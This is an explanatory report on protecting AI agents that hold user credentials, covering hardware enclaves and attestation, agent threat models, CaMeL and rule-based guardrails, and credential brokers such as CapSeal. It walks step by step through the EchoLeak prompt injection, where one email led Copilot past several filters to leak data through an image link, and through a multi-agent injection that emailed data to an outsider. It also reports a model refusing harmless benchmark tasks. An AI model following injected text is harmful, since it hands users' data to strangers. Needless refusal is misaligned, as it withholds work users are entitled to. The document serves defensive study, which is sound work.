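# Securing AI agents that hold credentials and act for users inside hardware enclaves

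## Agents with credentials and what an enclave can prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools and keeps memory to carry out a user's task. Most useful tasks need a credential, such as a password, API key, access token or signing key, which lets whoever holds it act on an account. An agent with a mailbox token can read and send the user's mail, but so can anyone who copies the token from the computer where the agent runs. That computer often belongs to someone other than the user.

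Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for this situation. Its basic unit is the enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. The operator is whoever controls the host machine, its storage and its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and could otherwise read or alter anything on it. An enclave can also give someone elsewhere signed evidence of which code it is running. This evidence doesn't show whether the code is any good, or whether a model inside the enclave will choose well when a stranger emails it a request.

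Agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Dots were first available to subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta launched Muse on September 8, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about a quarter of the people who created a Muse now use it daily, as reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

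OpenAI's Dot and Meta's Muse can both reach a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Muse makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, each Dot has its own cloud computer. Each Muse has one too. Both agents therefore work on machines that the user does not control, and Muse also stores credentials there.

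### The agent loop and where credentials sit

*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from Imperial College London (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), divides an agent into five layers: perception (reading), planning, memory, action (calling tools) and coordination (delegating).

An assistant asked to move a dentist's appointment reads the request, recent mail from the practice and the user's calendar. These enter the context window, the text the model works from at that moment. The model then plans to find a free slot, write to the practice and change the calendar entry. Each step becomes a tool call, a request to outside software, and the result comes back as more text. The loop runs until the practice confirms. The assistant may also save a note, such as a preference for mornings, to retrieve weeks later, or hand part of the job to another agent that specialises in bookings.

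An agent uses its credential when it calls a tool. The software around the model can attach the mailbox token to the outgoing request, so the model doesn't need to receive it. Between calls, the token stays in the agent's working memory or in a store beside it, near the conversation history and the retrieved documents. Forough and colleagues classify credential theft by an operator as a threat to the action layer, where a model's output turns into real effects with whatever rights the agent holds.

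Two protocols carry much of this traffic. Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, lets agents find and call tools. A tool server describes what it offers, and the agent sends requests in an agreed format. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have adopted it. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents send tasks and results to one another, including across company boundaries. Forough and colleagues examined both specifications in 2026 and found that neither had built-in attestation, so an agent connecting to a tool server had no standard way to check what code the server was running.

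Ordinary cloud services also hold credentials, but according to the survey, agents need separate treatment because conventional services keep their logic apart from their data. Programmers fix in advance what a conventional service will do, and each call it makes to another service carries a token with narrowly stated rights. In an agent, the model decides what to do next based on what it reads, so a document can redirect the agent without getting past any login. The limits of the agent's authority also exist largely as prose, in the system prompt and the user's request. When one agent delegates to a second, which then calls a tool, each of them can alter or misread that prose. Attestation can identify the code at every hop of this chain, but it cannot show that the user's intention was passed along accurately, and no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the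 user allowed.

### Four attackers

The survey ranks attackers by how much access they have to the machine. The content attacker ranks lowest, with no access, and plants material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply. This material carries a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The EchoLeak exploit of 2025 used a single email to make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. In such an attack, the hardware works correctly and the right program runs unaltered, but that program sends the user's data to the wrong place.

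The next attacker is a tenant who rents space on the same physical machine. This tenant doesn't control the hypervisor and so cannot simply read a neighbour's memory, but can infer something about what the neighbour is doing by timing shared caches or watching for contention on the memory bus. Sometimes a tenant can also read data left behind, as with the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, which exposed enough of another tenant's session in shared GPU memory to reconstruct whole conversations.

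The operator has far more power, and can copy an unprotected agent's memory, take its token, edit a tool's reply before the agent receives it, or restore an older copy of the disk. This matters even if the cloud company is honest, because an intruder who takes over its administration systems gains the same powers. Engineers built enclaves to stop attackers with this level of access.

The fourth attacker is a compromised peer agent that works on the same job and sends the other agents false results, forged messages or poisoned memories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised sub-agent in a company's pipeline can exploit the trust between peers to spread malicious instructions until it controls the whole network.

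Forough and colleagues conclude that enclaves directly address the threat from the operator and give meaningful protection against neighbouring tenants, though timing and other side channels remain. An enclave also helps establish which code a peer agent is running and that a message really came from it, but a peer with valid credentials can still send misleading content. Enclaves do very little against prompt injection. They keep the agent's data from the operator, but an agent that follows an injected instruction can give the same data away through its own tool calls. Enclaves therefore help least against the weakest attacker on the list, so the ranking by strength is a poor guide to how much protection an enclave gives.

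The cloud company that operates an enclave can still slow the agent down or switch it off, because nothing in the hardware forces the company to keep the enclave running. It can also watch the agent's traffic. Without reading the contents, it may learn which tools the agent contacted, when, and how many rounds a task took, which can be enough to reveal that a sensitive task exists.

### Enclave and sandbox

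An enclave protects a program from its host, whereas a sandbox confines a program that may misbehave, to protect the host. The two are easy to confuse because both isolate running code, and a virtual machine can serve as either.

Muse at its launch is a large-scale example of the sandbox. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's engineers designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack through the data it reads. Each user gets a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which holds the data and credentials for every connected service. Inside it, the agent and the tools it runs are in a container called the runtime cell. The cell has its own file system and a restricted set of system calls, and an administrator account inside it has no special rights outside. Security services run outside the cell. The agent never sees real credentials, and every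 interaction with the outside world passes through a component named Sentinel, which the agent cannot override.

The isolation around an agent's runtime matters as well. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that shortly before launch Meta fixed a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75% of adversarially crafted shell commands ran successfully on agents that lacked runtime isolation. Meta still treats the problem as open, and offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

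None of these barriers protects users' content from Meta. Meta owns the virtual machine and runs the hardware, and isolating the agent from that machine does not hide the machine's contents from Meta. Zuckerberg appeared to concede this in October when, as Сизов reported, he announced a future "Muse Confidential VM" that would stop even Meta from viewing users' content. The name suggests a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that encloses a whole virtual machine rather than one program.

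An agent with credentials may well need a sandbox inside its enclave. A confidential virtual machine keeps the operator out but does little to separate the programs within it. Forough and colleagues make this point about Intel's version, which they say offers little structure for keeping parts of the code apart once they are inside. If the model can open a shell in the same space as the mailbox token, a planted email might lead it to the token, and the hardware would hide this from anyone outside. The natural arrangement is to run the model in a sandbox within the enclave and keep the token outside that sandbox. A policy engine, which is code outside the model, sits next to the token and allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules.

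### Attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of what an enclave contains, which a person or program elsewhere, called the verifier, can check. Suppose the dentist assistant runs in a confidential virtual machine in a cloud company's data centre, and the user's phone holds the mailbox token. The phone acts as verifier and hands over the token only after the following exchange. The outline is the same across vendors, though details differ.

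1. The host loads the assistant's software, and the processor measures it. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the code and configuration that comes out differently if a single byte changes. Schematically, the hardware takes the pieces p₁, p₂, … pₙ in order and computes mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The last value, m, stands for everything loaded and for the order of loading.

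2. The phone sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains a signature from the hardware over the measurement, the firmware version, the nonce and the public key. In symbols the statement is Sign(m, v, H(nonce ‖ pk)). The signing key belongs to the processor, and the operator has no access to it.

3. The phone follows the chain of certificates from that signing key up to the root certificate of the manufacturer, for instance Intel or AMD. This establishes that a genuine processor made the statement. The phone also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the manufacturer has not revoked the key.

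4. The phone compares m with the value it expects for this release of the assistant, and confirms that the nonce is its own.

5. Only then does it encrypt the mailbox token with the enclave's public key and send it. The private half exists nowhere outside the enclave, so the operator, who carries the message, cannot open it.

Each check prevents a different substitution. Without the certificate chain, an ordinary program could imitate an enclave. Without the nonce, the operator could present an old statement from a machine that has since changed. Without a public key tied to the measurement, the verifier might check a genuine statement from one machine and send the token to another.

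Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which add a second statement for the verifier to check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes Intel and NVIDIA hardware on which the verifier checks Intel's statement about the virtual machine together with an NVIDIA report on the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only once the chain validates.

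The expected value in the fourth step is a hash, which means nothing to the user unless somebody has read the source code, built it, and published the resulting hash. They must do this again after every update. Files that the assistant fetches after starting, such as model weights, fall outside the measurement unless the measured code checks their hashes. Forough and colleagues make the general point that the evidence is only as useful as the verifier's ability to interpret it.

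### What each platform encloses

The location of the boundary varies between platforms, and it matters more for an agent than the platform's brand. The comparison follows the survey by Forough and colleagues.

| Platform | What it encloses | GPU memory | Where it suits an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of one program | Outside | Small sensitive parts, such as credential handling |
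| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Only with a confidential GPU | Complete agent services in the cloud |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Only with a confidential GPU | Separate cloud agents; no native confidential memory shared between machines |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the device's normal system | Outside | Narrow functions on phones, cars and embedded devices |
| Arm CCA | A "realm", in effect a confidential virtual machine | Outside, except in research prototypes | Newer Arm servers and devices, so far mostly in research |
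| NVIDIA confidential GPUs (H100 and later) | Memory and execution on the GPU | Inside | Large models, always with a CPU enclave such as TDX or SEV-SNP |

A smaller boundary leaves less code to trust. SGX has the narrowest boundary in the table, which also makes it awkward for running a whole agent, since an agent needs more memory and more outside connections than SGX handles comfortably. TDX and SEV-SNP run existing software with few changes, but their boundary includes a guest operating system and everything else in the virtual machine. In all of these arrangements, the mail provider, the tool servers and external storage stay outside the boundary, and the enclave can't control what happens to data after the assistant sends it to them.

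Asad and Grunseid describe data as encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports instead that GPU memory is protected by access controls but not encrypted, and that only the traffic between processor and GPU is encrypted. The difference could matter if an attacker can physically probe the chips. Yin and Wang also found that when several GPUs work together on NVIDIA's B300 servers, the host still manages the switches that connect them, and the customer can't verify the management software or the routing tables.

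### What protection costs

The most often cited figure for confidential GPUs, a 4–8% loss in throughput, comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested NVIDIA's H100 and found that the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. In the same study, running the model on a CPU inside an enclave reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. *EnclaveX* (2026) reproduced the GPU pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

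Measurements on the following generation, Blackwell, vary much more. Asad and Grunseid compared runs on one server of eight B200 GPUs, changing only the confidential settings, and measured losses of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with unmodified serving software. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27%. Both teams come from companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang's headline figures come from single runs during a limited period of access to the hardware.

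The papers attribute the slowdown to the same cause, which helps explain the spread in their results. Computation on the GPU is almost unaffected. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication at 0.998 of its normal speed. The slowdown occurs on the path between processor and GPU, where every message needs encryption and extra handling. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In their synthetic test of one step of text generation, with about 181 such instructions, confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into a single submission cut that to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of one performance gap by changing one scheduling setting. They also found that the relative slowdown grows as GPUs get faster, because the confidential path does not speed up with them.

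The 4–8% figure therefore describes the H100 fairly well, but it is risky to apply it to anything else. Agents may also see higher penalties than these averages. Asad and Grunseid found higher penalties for work with long inputs and short outputs, which resembles an assistant reading a long email thread and then issuing a one-line tool call. In Yin and Wang's tests, the time to restore a model's saved working state more than doubled before they adjusted the software. Such a delay could slow an agent that keeps returning to paused tasks. None of these benchmarks timed a full agent loop, and Asad and Grunseid left out the time that attestation and starting the virtual machine take.

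### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

Everything the phone learns in the mailbox example rests on four assumptions, which Forough and colleagues set out explicitly.

The hardware must behave as specified, and researchers have found cases where it does not. The Foreshadow attack extracted keys from Intel SGX by exploiting the way processors execute instructions ahead of time, and the later TEE.fail attacks targeted attestation through physical access to the machine. An attacker who obtains a processor's signing key can forge a statement with a valid signature, so the third step of the exchange would no longer prove anything.

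The measured code must also be trustworthy. Attestation rules out a substitution after the developer published the hash, but it can't detect problems introduced earlier. A model poisoned during training, or a program with a backdoor in its source, still produces the expected measurement and runs normally inside the enclave.

The signatures, the hash function and the encrypted channel that carries the token must all be secure. An attacker who forged a signature could make any computer look like a genuine enclave, and one who broke the encryption could read the token in transit.

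Finally, the guarantee depends on what the verifier checks. A phone app that checks the certificate chain but doesn't compare the enclave's measurement with the expected value will accept any genuine enclave, including one running the operator's own program. An app that ignores firmware versions will accept hardware with known vulnerabilities.

Even a careful verifier learns mainly about the code, and much less about the data the code has loaded. An operator who cannot read the assistant's encrypted disk may still be able to replace it with an older copy, which is called a rollback attack. Unless the designers have added a way to detect old state, the assistant will pass every check and then act on permissions the user has since withdrawn.

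## EchoLeak: an email that made an office assistant leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and drafts text inside Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, using the user's access rights to search the organisation's data. It could reach the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Only employees could ask Copilot questions, but it also read the emails they received, which anyone could send.

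The research group Ravia heads, then called Aim Labs, discovered the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. The group showed that one email from an outsider could make Copilot send confidential material to a server the outsider controlled. Anything in the model's context window could leak, including the chat history and any files and messages Copilot had fetched to answer the user's question.

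### The sequence of failures

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts, without reproducing it. Several safeguards had to fail in turn. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, but the email looked like ordinary business correspondence and the classifier let it through. The email then stayed in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search placed the email in the context window beside internal documents, even though the email came from a stranger. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing a web address with confidential text in it.

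Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The link pointed to an image, which the program displaying the answer tried to load automatically. The last barrier was a browser setting called a content security policy, which allowed images only from approved domains. But one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch outside addresses on request, and it carried the confidential text to the attacker's server while the user saw at most a broken image.

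Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack works only if the user asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. This requirement gave little protection. Aim Labs found that Copilot could retrieve a single email for questions on many topics.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in an entry that GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, mainly because its analysts did not count the flaw as affecting anything beyond the component that contained it. Neither Microsoft nor the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded real attackers using it.

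Reddy and Gujral describe two reported changes. Copilot now strips links and images of this type from incoming outside content, and there are options to restrict its use of external communications. These changes limit how an attacker can get content in and data out, but they don't change how the model handles an email it has read.

### Why a stranger's text carried the user's authority

A language model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved email as one stream of text. It has no equivalent of the separation that a database program can keep between its commands and the values a visitor types into a form. Training only makes the model more likely to follow the right parts of the text. Prompt injection exploits this, and a filter has no fixed pattern to look for because an injected instruction can be worded in any way.

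The attack also depended on Copilot's authority. The sender of the email had no right to open the company's files, but Copilot could open them with the employee's rights, and it used those rights while following the sender's text. Ravia compares this to a familiar weakness in operating systems, where a program with few rights gets a more privileged one to act for it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, noted that similar leaks had already turned up in a dozen products. He traces them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An agent with a mailbox token has all three. If it saves what it reads, injected text can stay in its memory, as researchers showed with ElizaOS agents that control money.

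### The same email sent to an enclave

Suppose Microsoft had run the whole assistant in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, and the employee's computer had checked the attestation before releasing the mailbox token. The email would still arrive through the mail service, and the attestation would remain valid because the email comes in as data after the measurement. The model would write the same answer, and the enclave would send it over an encrypted channel to the employee's computer, which is outside the enclave. The computer would load the image, and the attacker would receive the text.

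Attestation verifies which program is running, but the program's output also depends on its input, and the sender of the email chooses part of that input. To conclude that the output is harmless, someone would have to show separately that the program behaves well on every input an attacker might supply, and nobody has shown this for a language model that reads free text.

Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. Hardware is not among Chu's seven layers, so the result applies to enclaves only by analogy, but the EchoLeak replay fits it well. An enclave might even make such a leak harder to investigate, because the operator's staff could no longer inspect the conversation that caused it. An enclave can protect a policy engine from the operator, as the research runtime Omega does, but the engine still needs rules that catch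 the leak.

### Later flaws and newer models

Copilot has had similar flaws since. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-42824, which the security company Varonis had found and named SearchLeak. According to The Next Web, it chained three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search and could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it critical but scores it at 6.5, lower than EchoLeak, in part because the user had to act. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation. An October 2025 flaw in Word's Copilot, listed in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), scored 9.3. Its short description, command injection that discloses information, could fit a prompt injection or another kind of bug.

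Newer models follow planted instructions much less often than older ones, at least in standard tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) simulated email, banking, chat and travel accounts and divided the work among several agents. They ran 949 attacks against each model without any added defence.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
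| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

Flash Lite's attack rate is probably low partly because it is a weak model that completes few tasks of any kind. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 have since had successors.

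The attacks in this test were also fixed in advance. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let an automated attacker revise its text after seeing which attempts succeeded. The PIGuard filter had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running the older GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks got through. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large exercise in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested, and they warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity.

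### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a privileged model sees the user's request, but never the emails or documents, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the emails and documents, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or a summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and tags each value with its source and who may read it.

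For the dentist's appointment, the plan might be to fetch the practice's latest email, have the quarantined model extract the time offered, check the calendar and reply. An instruction hidden in the email to forward the whole mailbox would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot add a forwarding step to the plan.

Let u be the user's request, x the untrusted content and M the model. An ordinary agent chooses its actions as M(u, x), so x can lead to any action the agent's tools allow. CaMeL first computes a plan P = M(u), then carries out P(x). Here x can supply values and select among branches already in P, but it can't add new branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

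An attacker who controls the values can still do harm, for instance by making the quarantined model return the wrong address for the reply. To guard against this, the interpreter checks the tags before each tool call against policies, such as a rule that private data may go only to people entitled to read it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against planted false data. Separating the plan from the data cut attack success from 49.1% to 25.0%, and ordinary policies lowered it only to 23.1%. It fell to zero under strict tracking, which also follows indirect influence, such as a value that decides which branch runs.

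In those tests the policies also covered the agent's final answer. This matters for EchoLeak because Copilot sent nothing through a tool, and the data left when the user's program displayed the answer. A plan to search, summarise and show the result would have run exactly as written. CaMeL would probably have stopped the leak only with a policy that treated loading an image as sending data to whoever hosts it.

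### What CaMeL costs and where it stops

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points in tasks completed, and a drop of 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models they tested. Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's reply before seeing it, so developers have to document the format of every reply in advance.

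Those drops occurred with no policies on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without policy checks. The checks blocked every attack, but usefulness collapsed. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal analysis that helps explain the trade-off. In its example, a rule that stops the plan from acting on a false answer from the quarantined model also blocks a true one, because both carry the same tag. A system can ask the user to decide such cases, but *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that people who see many security prompts start approving them without reading them.

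CaMeL offers little protection when a user asks an agent to read a file and do what it says, because the user has given the file's author permission to give instructions. In the *LLMbda Calculus* tests, the planner handled one such request by writing a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, and an attack succeeded with policies off. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in undefended agents. On GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for more precise requests.

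CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents delegate. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database containing planted text, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with an untrusted tool has this weakness. They fix it by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeping the tags attached. Across the five models in the table, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

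### Rule-based guardrails

A simpler kind of policy engine checks each tool call against fixed business rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* for agents with narrow jobs: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, code confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer. They judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 security and safety requirements across the three settings, and that nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks.

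When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the setting. With the checks in place, they broke none, because the code rejects every call that breaks a rule. The in-car assistant running GPT-5 also completed more of its tasks with the checks, 72% compared with 59%. The airline agents improved slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the explanation returned with a refused call lets the agent try a permitted alternative.

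The guarantee covers only rules that someone has written. Code could not enforce some requirements, such as not inventing information or judging whether a customer had really asked for compensation. For the medical agent, the researchers left out ten enforceable rules because they lacked the medical knowledge to write them. The hostile tests used manipulative users rather than planted documents, although a check on a tool call works the same way whatever prompted the call.

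An office assistant is a harder case because its tasks are open-ended. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent benchmarks. They found checkable rules for the agent as a whole in five of the 25 benchmarks for narrow jobs and in none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. In 2025, Copilot did have one strict rule of this kind, a list of domains from which an answer could load images. The browser enforced the list correctly, but the data still leaked through a Microsoft service on it.

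## CapSeal and credential vaults

The EchoLeak email could extract documents but did not give its sender Copilot's credentials, so the leak ended when Microsoft changed its servers. A stolen credential is harder to contain because a thief can usually use it from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it.

### How credentials leak

When a user pastes an API key into a chat, the key enters the model's context window. From there it can spread to the conversation history, logs, saved memories and generated code, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues describe in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). An attacker can then use an injected instruction to ask the agent for any copy it can reach.

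Developers often keep keys out of the prompt by putting them in environment variables, the settings an operating system passes to a program at startup. But scripts the agent runs can usually read those variables too. Microsoft found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside automated software-building jobs, could expose the job's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content.

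Credentials also leak through logs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that this was the most common route in agent skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts. They sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace, ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials, and confirmed problems in 520. Of the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness rather than malice, 73.5% involved debugging output. A developer prints a token to check that a login works and forgets to remove the line. On an ordinary computer the token appears on the developer's own screen, but agent software captures printed output and adds it to the context window, where the model can repeat it. Another 18.2% of the issues were keys written directly into the source code or documentation. Some of these keys remained in more than 50 independent copies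 of the code after the original developers deleted them.

Overly broad permissions make each of these leaks worse. Many agents use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to part of an account without sharing the password. An assistant that only needs to read a calendar may hold a token that can also send mail, so anyone who steals the token can do both.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 5, 2026) describes attackers who used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which applications use to prove their identity. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organisations. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the sign-ins began on October 28 with credentials that were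 still valid. In one case the attackers took credentials and data from Azure storage accounts and from Azure Key Vaults, Microsoft's service for storing secrets.

The stolen secrets belonged to OAuth applications, which may not be AI agents, but agents' secrets are exposed in the same place. The security company GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 were valid. The Key Vault theft also points to a limit of relying on storage alone, because a vault that releases secrets to an authorised application will release them to anyone who can sign in as that application.

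### Use without export

The remedy is to let the agent use a credential without receiving it. A broker, a program outside the model, holds the credential. To write to the dentist, the agent sends the broker the message and the name of the mailbox connection. The broker checks the request against its rules, attaches the token, contacts the mail service and returns only the result. An injected instruction to reveal the token fails because the agent doesn't have it. Meta's Muse uses this kind of arrangement.

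Cloud key-management services have long signed and decrypted data for applications without releasing the encryption keys. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out that these services are designed for trustworthy applications, whereas a document planted by an attacker can steer an agent.

Hiding the original secret is not enough if the agent receives something equally useful in exchange. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to withhold "reusable authority", defined as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, using either the secret itself or anything derived from it that the service accepts. A session token that the agent could replay would give it this authority.

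### How CapSeal works

CapSeal is a prototype broker that runs on the same computer as the agent. The agent reaches it through MCP, so the broker's functions look like ordinary tools. The agent first opens a session, and the operating system identifies the calling process, so another program can't pass as the agent just by claiming to be it.

Next, the agent requests a capability, a narrow permission for one kind of action. The request refers to the secret by name and lists the limits on its use, such as one web address and one data format. A policy engine grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval. If the engine grants it, the agent receives a handle that works only within that session.

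Each time the agent uses the handle, it adds a sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp to the request. The broker checks that the session is active, the handle has not expired or been revoked, the message is new, and the agent has calls left in its quota. It then checks the policy again. If any check fails, the broker refuses the request without using the secret.

A request that passes goes to a typed executor, a piece of broker code written for one kind of action. Jin and colleagues chose this over a general proxy because an agent could steer a general proxy to a different destination or reshape its requests. They built two executors:

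- The HTTP executor handles calls to web services. It checks the method, host, path, size and headers, and rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies. It also compares the body of the request with a declared schema, inserts the key itself, and removes credentials from the reply.
- The SSH executor runs commands on remote machines. The capability fixes the host, the user and the beginning of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the amount of output. The executor also compares the server's public key with a stored value, so a different server under the same name fails the check.

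The broker records every grant, use and revocation in an append-only log, but not the credential itself. The log's entries form a cryptographic chain, so anyone checking it can detect later changes. Jin and colleagues did not anchor the log in an outside record, so someone who controls the machine could probably rewrite the whole chain, unless the optional signatures use a key kept elsewhere.

### What the CapSeal tests measured

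Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent the secret directly. They used scripted prompts for three situations: a legitimate request, an attempt to make the agent reveal the key, and an attempt to use the key outside its permitted scope. The two baselines produced identical results.

| Outcome | HTTP baselines | HTTP with CapSeal | SSH baselines | SSH with CapSeal |
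|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key appeared in output | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate request completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal improved on the baselines only in HTTP key leakage, as expected, since the agent never had the key. The tests provide no evidence that CapSeal's constraints prevent misuse, because attempts at misuse also failed against the baselines. The 95% confidence interval for unauthorised use extends up to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials for each figure.

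In 500 trials per protocol against local servers, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. A user would not notice this delay, because a model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

### The Corvic vault study

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores each credential in a connector, a record that also names the service the credential is for. Code written by an agent runs in a sandbox and receives only the connector's identifier. When the code contacts the named service, the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox.

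Two experiments in Corvic's Python sandbox each used a single connector, one for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service. The expected result of every probe was recorded beforehand. Of the 16 scored probes, five tested whether the vault attached the credential only for the right host, and one tested whether an authorised call worked. The other ten covered environment variables, files, unrelated sites, the credential's visibility to the code, and the cloud provider's internal identity service, with two probes for each.

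All 16 tests produced the expected results. The GitHub call succeeded although the code supplied no credential. The researchers found no secret in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and none of the 12 usual credential files. The key did not appear in responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. While the GitHub connector was attached, OpenAI's API rejected a call because it lacked authentication.

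The FRED call failed because the connector put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL. No credential leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored the failure separately as a functional fault rather than a security one.

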